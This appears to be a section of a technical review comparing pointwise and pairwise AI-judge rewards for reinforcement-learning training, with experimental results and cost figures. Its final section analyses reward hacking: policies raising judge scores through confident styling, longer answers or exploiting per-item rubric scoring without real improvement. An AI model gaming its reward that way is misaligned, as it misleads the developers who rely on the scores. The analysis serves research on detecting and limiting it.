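Adding a second reward creates a similar problem. Suppose a response gets one extra point for staying within a length limit. If the first note scored 8 but is too long, and the second scored 7 and is short enough, both end up with 8. If the judge had used wider gaps and given the notes 9, 7, 7 and 5, the first would still be ahead, by 9 to 8. Whether the judge scores high or low overall makes no difference here, but the wider its gaps, the less a point for length counts. The trainer can normalise the two rewards separately before adding them,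 but then a tiny difference in the judge's scores could count as much as a large one.

Methods such as PPO replace the group mean with a value function, which estimates the expected reward. If the value function learned only the overall average of 5.5, an ordinary note with a score of 7 would get an advantage of 1.5 before any normalisation, while the best proof, with a score of 5, would get −0.5. Training would reinforce the ordinary note and discourage the best proof. A value function that distinguishes between types of prompt can learn to predict 7 for notes and 4 for proofs, which removes the error. But this takes training examples, and it may work poorly for unusual prompts.

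A fixed threshold has no such correction. If developers train only on responses that score at least 7, they keep three of the notes and none of the proofs. If a judge scores most responses above 8, the same threshold would remove almost nothing. Developers can instead keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which only requires ranking the responses within each group, but they will then keep one of the four proofs even though all four are bad.

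## Which kind of judge trains the better model?

With the same judge model, comparing every pair of responses usually trains a better policy than scoring each response once. The advantage ranges from about one point to ten, depending on the task and the judge. On questions with checkable answers, though, a judge trained for pointwise scoring performed about as well as pairwise judges and cut policy training time by more than half. Most of these experiments use only one training run per reward, and the pairwise reward nearly always uses more judge calls.

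### One image judge, seven rewards

Chang and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on groups of eight images. Seven of their rewards came from the same judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered without written reasoning. They measured progress with HPSv2.1, a separate model that predicts which images people prefer. The win rate is the share of prompts on which HPSv2.1 rated the trained generator's image above the original generator's, so 50% means no improvement.

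| Reward | Judge calls per group | Rank correlation with HPSv2.1 | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 | 0.33 | 56.2% | – |
| Listwise, one order | 1 | 0.36 | 55.0% | 58.6% |
| Listwise, eight orders averaged | 8 | 0.39 | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 0.39 | 60.4% | – |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 0.41 | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| All pairs, both orders, votes | 56 | 0.48 | 63.2% | 69.9% |
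| All pairs, both orders, summed log-odds | 56 | 0.51 | 66.4% | 74.3% |

The correlation column shows how closely each reward's ranking of the images in a group matched HPSv2.1's. Rewards with a closer match generally trained a better generator.

The reward in the table's last row beat the pointwise reward by 10.2 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 14.2) and one-order all-pairs comparison by 3.4 points (0.5 to 6.4). The 3.4-point margin differs slightly from the table because it includes eight extra runs of each method.

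An experiment with only one run per reward could easily rank these rewards in the wrong order. Each reward in the table had 16 runs with different random seeds, and the win rates of runs with the same reward had a standard deviation of five or six points. If the variation is roughly normal, a single run of each would have put the pointwise reward ahead of the best pairwise one about one time in ten, and one-order comparison ahead of two-order comparison about three times in ten.

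Judging pairs in one order added noise. The judge picked the image shown first 62.5% of the time, and the program always put the lower-numbered image first. The average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last, although an image's number has nothing to do with its quality. Asking in both orders and counting votes raised the win rate by only 0.6 points. Adding up the judge's log-odds instead, which measure how strongly it favours one image, raised it by a further 3.2 points, because pairs with conflicting votes still get a winner. Much of the gain thus came from information that a printed verdict leaves out, and a pointwise judge's expected score recovers the same kind of information.

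Two-order comparison gave the better reward but was slower. A training step took 81.2 seconds with two-order comparison and 43.6 seconds with one listwise call. Generating the images and updating the model took 41.8 seconds in both cases, so judging took 39.4 seconds with two-order comparison and 1.8 seconds with the listwise call. Extra training didn't make up for the listwise reward's weakness. After 600 steps and 7.3 GPU-hours, it had a win rate of 58.6%, below the 66.4% that two-order comparison reached after 200 steps and 4.5 GPU-hours. One-order comparison also stayed behind two-order comparison when it got the same computing time. Chang and colleagues don't report this check for the pointwise reward.

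People preferred the two-order model's images to the original generator's in 62.0% of judgments, and to the one-order model's in 54.6%. They didn't compare its images with the pointwise-trained model's, so the 10.2-point lead comes from an automatic measure. On 992 new prompts, the lead over pointwise training was 8.8 points by HPSv2.1 and 6.0 by another preference model, ImageReward. On prompts from the public benchmark GenAI-Bench, it was 3.0 points by VQAScore, which checks whether an image matches its prompt.

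### Chat responses

The Meta researchers who tested a random pivot, where the judge compares each response with one member of the group, ran a similar experiment on text. Their policy and judge both started as the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They trained the policy on 1,000 chat prompts with eight responses each, and had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 grade the results. The figures are win rates against fixed opponents. The length-controlled column corrects for the graders' preference for long answers.

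| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.5% | 39.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Pointwise | 8 | 40.1% | 46.2% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Random pivot, both orders | 14 | 41.0% | 42.8% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 43.9% | 49.2% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0% | 48.1% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

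All-pairs comparison beat pointwise scoring on every measure. The difference was clearest on hard prompts, where pointwise training made the policy slightly worse and all-pairs training improved it. The margin of error on those figures, about 0.8 points either way, covers only the grading and not the variation between training runs. The judge was also very small and had not been trained to judge, which probably hurts pointwise scoring more because it relies on the judge scoring consistently across responses.

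A stronger pointwise judge worked well on mathematics. The same researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on the policy's own responses and used it to score solutions one at a time, without an answer key. The policy's average on five competitions rose from 35.2% to 43.4%, while the best scalar reward model raised it to only 36.1%. When they trained the judge on other models' responses instead, the policy reached 40.4% to 41.1%, slightly less than the 41.9% it reached with the untrained judge. The choice of training responses therefore changed the policy's average by two or three points, even with the same judging format. They didn't try a pairwise judge on these problems.

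### Long research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long reports. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judged eight reports per prompt against a rubric of five to seven items. The same model then graded the finished policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks. The untrained policy scored 32.13.

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
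|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, one overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Pointwise, one score per rubric item | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Pointwise, one score per item, with GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Three knockouts | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Eight tournaments in groups of four | 41.17 | 55.09 |

GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises separate rewards before combining them. After one epoch (a pass through the training data), all-pairs comparison led the best pointwise reward by 3.5 points. After two epochs, GDPO matched all-pairs comparison. Training on a single overall score gave the worst result, leaving the policy's score almost exactly the same as before training.

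The number of repeated tournaments had an erratic effect. More repeats should make the reward less noisy, yet three knockouts did best after one epoch and then declined, while four started poorly and ended near the top. Each setting had only one training run, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the whole pattern. The best tournament score is also misleading, because it is the highest of ten settings, while all-pairs comparison had only one run. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, only about a point above all-pairs comparison each time. In the image experiments, three knockouts did slightly worse than one-order all-pairs comparison. These results support tournaments as a substitute that needs fewer comparisons, but not as a better reward.

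On average, pointwise training could make seven passes through the data in the time all-pairs training took to make one. But scoring each rubric item separately takes 40 to 56 calls per prompt, more than the 28 needed to compare every pair. GDPO relies on those separate scores, so the pointwise reward that caught up was not the one that needed the fewest calls.

The way the trainer combined rewards may also have handicapped pointwise scoring. It divided the overall score by ten and added one point for following the required output format. Suppose four responses score 8, 7, 7 and 7, and the last breaks the format. Their rewards are 1.8, 1.7, 1.7 and 0.7. The format failure accounts for most of the standard deviation, so the advantage of the 8 is only 0.22 higher than that of the correctly formatted 7s. With pairwise scoring, if the best response wins all three of its comparisons and the others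 win one each, the same format rule gives rewards of 2, 1.33, 1.33 and 0.33, and the best response's advantage is 1.12 higher. Pairwise rewards therefore gave quality more weight whenever a response broke the format. GDPO's separate normalisation reduces this imbalance, which may partly explain why it caught up.

Another weakness is that the judge used in training also graded the results. *Tournament-GRPO* partly addresses this by having a different Qwen model regrade the policies after one epoch. The policy trained by comparing all pairs still narrowly beat the best pointwise policy, 35.5 to 33.5, and four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1. The all-pairs policy also had a small lead on HealthBench-Professional, a test of medical responses, where it scored 51.7 and the pointwise policies scored 48.2 to 50.6.

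None of the judges in this experiment explained its answers. The results, like those of the image experiments, therefore apply more to language models that give quick scores or verdicts than to judges that write a critique first.

### Questions with checkable answers

Song and colleagues did use judges that reason in writing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct, a collection of web questions and answers, and tested it on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subject areas. With one IRPM score per response, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, higher than with the pairwise judge RRM-32B or a scalar Skywork model. IRPM beat another pairwise judge, RM-R1-32B, only with four votes per response, which raised accuracy to 56.6%.

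Training the larger Qwen2.5-14B with IRPM's rewards raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. A model trained with the known answers on four times as much data reached 66.6% on MMLU-Pro and 43.4% on GPQA. IRPM's scores were therefore a good substitute for an answer key, which IRPM did not have.

The exam has fixed answers, which makes this stronger evidence of real improvement than a grade from another language model. But it doesn't isolate the effect of pointwise judging, because the judges also had different amounts of training data. IRPM was trained on about 21,000 preference pairs, RM-R1 on 73,000 examples and RRM on 420,000. RRM also compared each response with only four opponents, so the experiment didn't test a full round robin. The text gives eight responses per prompt, but the list of settings gives four. Eight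 seems more likely, since each response in a group of four has only three possible opponents.

The task probably suits pointwise judging because a 32-billion-parameter judge can often answer questions that are hard for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and can then mark each response against its own solution. Creative writing has no such solution, so these results may not carry over to it.

In a separate speed test, Song and colleagues trained all three kinds of judge from Qwen3-32B on the same data. Judge training used eight GPUs, and policy training used 16, half of which ran the judge. The last column converts the times to GPU-hours.

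| Judge | Judge training | Policy training | Judge time per step | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 21 h | 38 h | 133 s | 776 |
| IRPM | 82 h | 47 h | 210 s | 1,408 |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 h | 108 h | 560 s | 2,208 |

IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1 but saved 61 hours of policy training, for a net saving of 39 hours, or 36% of the GPU-hours. The judge only has to be trained once, so each further policy trained with it would save another 61 hours. The pairwise judge would use fewer GPU-hours overall if the policy run were shorter than about 18% of this one, measured in GPU-hours.

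The scalar model still took by far the least time overall. Most of IRPM's extra time went into training the judge. Once the judges were trained, policy training took only about a quarter longer with IRPM than with the scalar model.

### A fixed opponent and a scalar score

Comparison can also help when each response is compared with only one other. Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance trained a 70-billion-parameter model with PPO in two ways (*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, 2025). One run used a scalar reward model. In the other, a language model judged whether each response was better than a fixed anchor response, and the reward was its probability of answering "yes", averaged over both orders of the pair. This takes two calls per response, so the number of calls grows linearly with the number of responses.

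The anchor-based run averaged 52.3 on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for the scalar-reward run, and did better on six of eight public benchmarks. Its largest gain was four points on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules, and its largest loss was 1.5 points on programming problems. The experiment can't separate the effects of several differences between the runs. Besides adding an opponent, the anchor-based run used a judge that drew on the language model's ability to answer a question, a reward that was a probability between 0 and 1, and a value function that also took the anchor as input.

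The choice of anchor mattered about as much. On a smaller model, the average score was 39.2 with a single random response as the anchor, 41.7 with the best of 30 responses and 41.2 with the best of 50. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline after 30 to the scalar model that picked the anchors, because its highest scores become less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Even the worst of five responses was a better anchor than a random one, with an average score of 40.1. Their explanation is that a random response may be good for one prompt and poor for the next, so beating it doesn't always indicate the same quality.

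### Why near-equal scores are a problem

Suppose a policy has improved until its four responses to a prompt are equally good. A pointwise judge that averages several votes gives them 8.6, 8.5, 8.5 and 8.4. The mean is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. *Pref-GRPO* calls such values illusory advantages, because training treats a tiny difference in score as a large difference in quality.

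Four identical scores would waste the computation but do no harm. With scores of 9, 9, 9 and 8.5, the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the weakest response, but the tied scores don't show which of the other three is best. As more responses reach the top of the scale, such groups become more common.

A simple model shows why the problem grows during training. Let q be the standard deviation of the responses' true quality within a group, and e the standard deviation of the judge's random error. If the two are independent, the share of the reward variance that comes from error is:

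e² / (q² + e²)

Early in training, with q = 1 and e = 0.5, error accounts for 20% of the variance. If the responses later become more alike and q falls to 0.2, error's share rises to 86%. GRPO scales the advantages to the same overall size in both cases, so the later updates are just as large but consist mostly of noise. Averaging eight votes with independent errors would reduce error's share from 86% to 44%. This may be one reason four votes helped IRPM train a better policy.

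Pairwise rewards can have the same problem. If eight responses are equally good and the judge must choose a winner each time, it chooses at random. The win rates then have a typical standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the judge ranks eight different responses without contradictions. Random verdicts thus produce more than half the spread of a consistent ranking, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the two spreads equal. Comparison helps if the judge is more accurate on close pairs or can declare a tie. The correlations in the image experiments suggest that greater accuracy was the main advantage there.

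Leaving out the division has its own cost. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on the size of a policy update:

‖∇J‖² ≤ E[A²] × Tr(F)

The left side is the squared length of the policy gradient, which sets the direction and size of the update. E[A²] is the average squared advantage, and Tr(F) measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. If the advantage is the reward minus its mean, E[A²] is the variance of the rewards. A judge that gives nearly equal rewards therefore causes small updates and slow learning, even when it ranks the responses correctly. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation sets E[A²] to 1 within each group, which removes the slowdown but brings back the amplified noise.

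The reports experiment does not clearly show which drawback is worse. It included Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes the division and makes other changes. After two epochs, Dr. GRPO did better than GRPO when trained with one overall score (37.4 to 32.1), but worse when trained with one score per rubric item (37.5 to 41.2).

A judge whose rewards are more spread out doesn't necessarily train a better model. Bai and colleagues used two pointwise judges to train the same image editor. By step 300, the standard deviation of rewards within a group had fallen by 14.9% with their 9-billion-parameter judge and by 50.5% with the 72-billion-parameter EditScore. They interpret the smaller fall as a more useful training signal. But the final editors scored almost the same on the ImgEdit benchmark, at 4.52 and 4.51, and the one trained with EditScore did slightly better on one of two other tests.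 GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so halving it need not weaken the updates as long as the ranking stays accurate.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a policy learns to raise its reward without producing better responses. Every judge has weaknesses a policy can exploit, but pointwise and pairwise rewards create different incentives.

A pointwise scale has a maximum, so if confident wording is enough to earn a 10, neither more of it nor a real improvement raises the reward. With a win rate, a response can always gain by sounding slightly more confident than the other responses in its group. Tripathi and colleagues found that restyling the losing answer reversed pairwise preferences far more often than pointwise ones. They didn't train policies on these judgments, but training reinforces whatever sways the judge, so pairwise rewards could encourage this kind of style more strongly.

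The chat experiment suggests that both formats can reward longer responses. Before training, the policy's raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 1.7 points above its length-controlled win rate. The gap grew to 6.1 points after pointwise training and 5.3 after all-pairs training. With the random pivot it was 1.8, although that result comes from a single run.

In the reports experiment, the clearest warning sign came from the policy trained on a separate score for each rubric item. It was the best of the pointwise group after one epoch when the training judge graded the reports, but it scored 24.2 and came last among the trained policies when the other Qwen model graded them. It may have learned what earned high scores from the training judge on each item instead of how to write a better report. The all-pairs policy beat every pointwise policy under both graders, but one grader change and one run per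 method can't establish that pairwise rewards are safer in general.

An anchor can limit the incentive to exaggerate. In the ByteDance method the reward is a probability, so it flattens out once a response clearly beats the anchor. Raising a response's lead from 2 to 3 on the log-odds scale adds 0.072 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Xu and colleagues argue that this keeps training from pushing the policy toward higher rewards on prompts where it already does well. They attribute the gains in reasoning to reduced reward hacking, but they don't measure hacking directly.

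A pointwise judge could use the same safeguard. The trainer would score the anchor once, subtract its score from each response's score, and apply the logistic function to the difference. Xu and colleagues include this formula but don't report a training run with it. The protection would also be weaker in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can scale a difference of 0.004 back up to a full-sized advantage. PPO without this division keeps the difference small.

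The image experiments show that a model can score higher on a reward without producing images that people prefer. With HPSv2.1 as the judge, training directly on its scalar scores produced a win rate of 83.6%, compared with 66.4% for two-order comparison. But people preferred the two-order model's images in 58.1% of judgments. On GenEval, which checks whether images contain the requested objects, two-order comparison raised the score from 67.0 to 69.1, while HPSv2.1 training raised it only to 67.3. Chang and colleagues also checked the pairwise-trained generator after 600 steps for garish colours and repetitive images, two common symptoms of reward hacking. Its colour saturation was within 1.4% of the original generator's, and its images retained 94% of the original's diversity.
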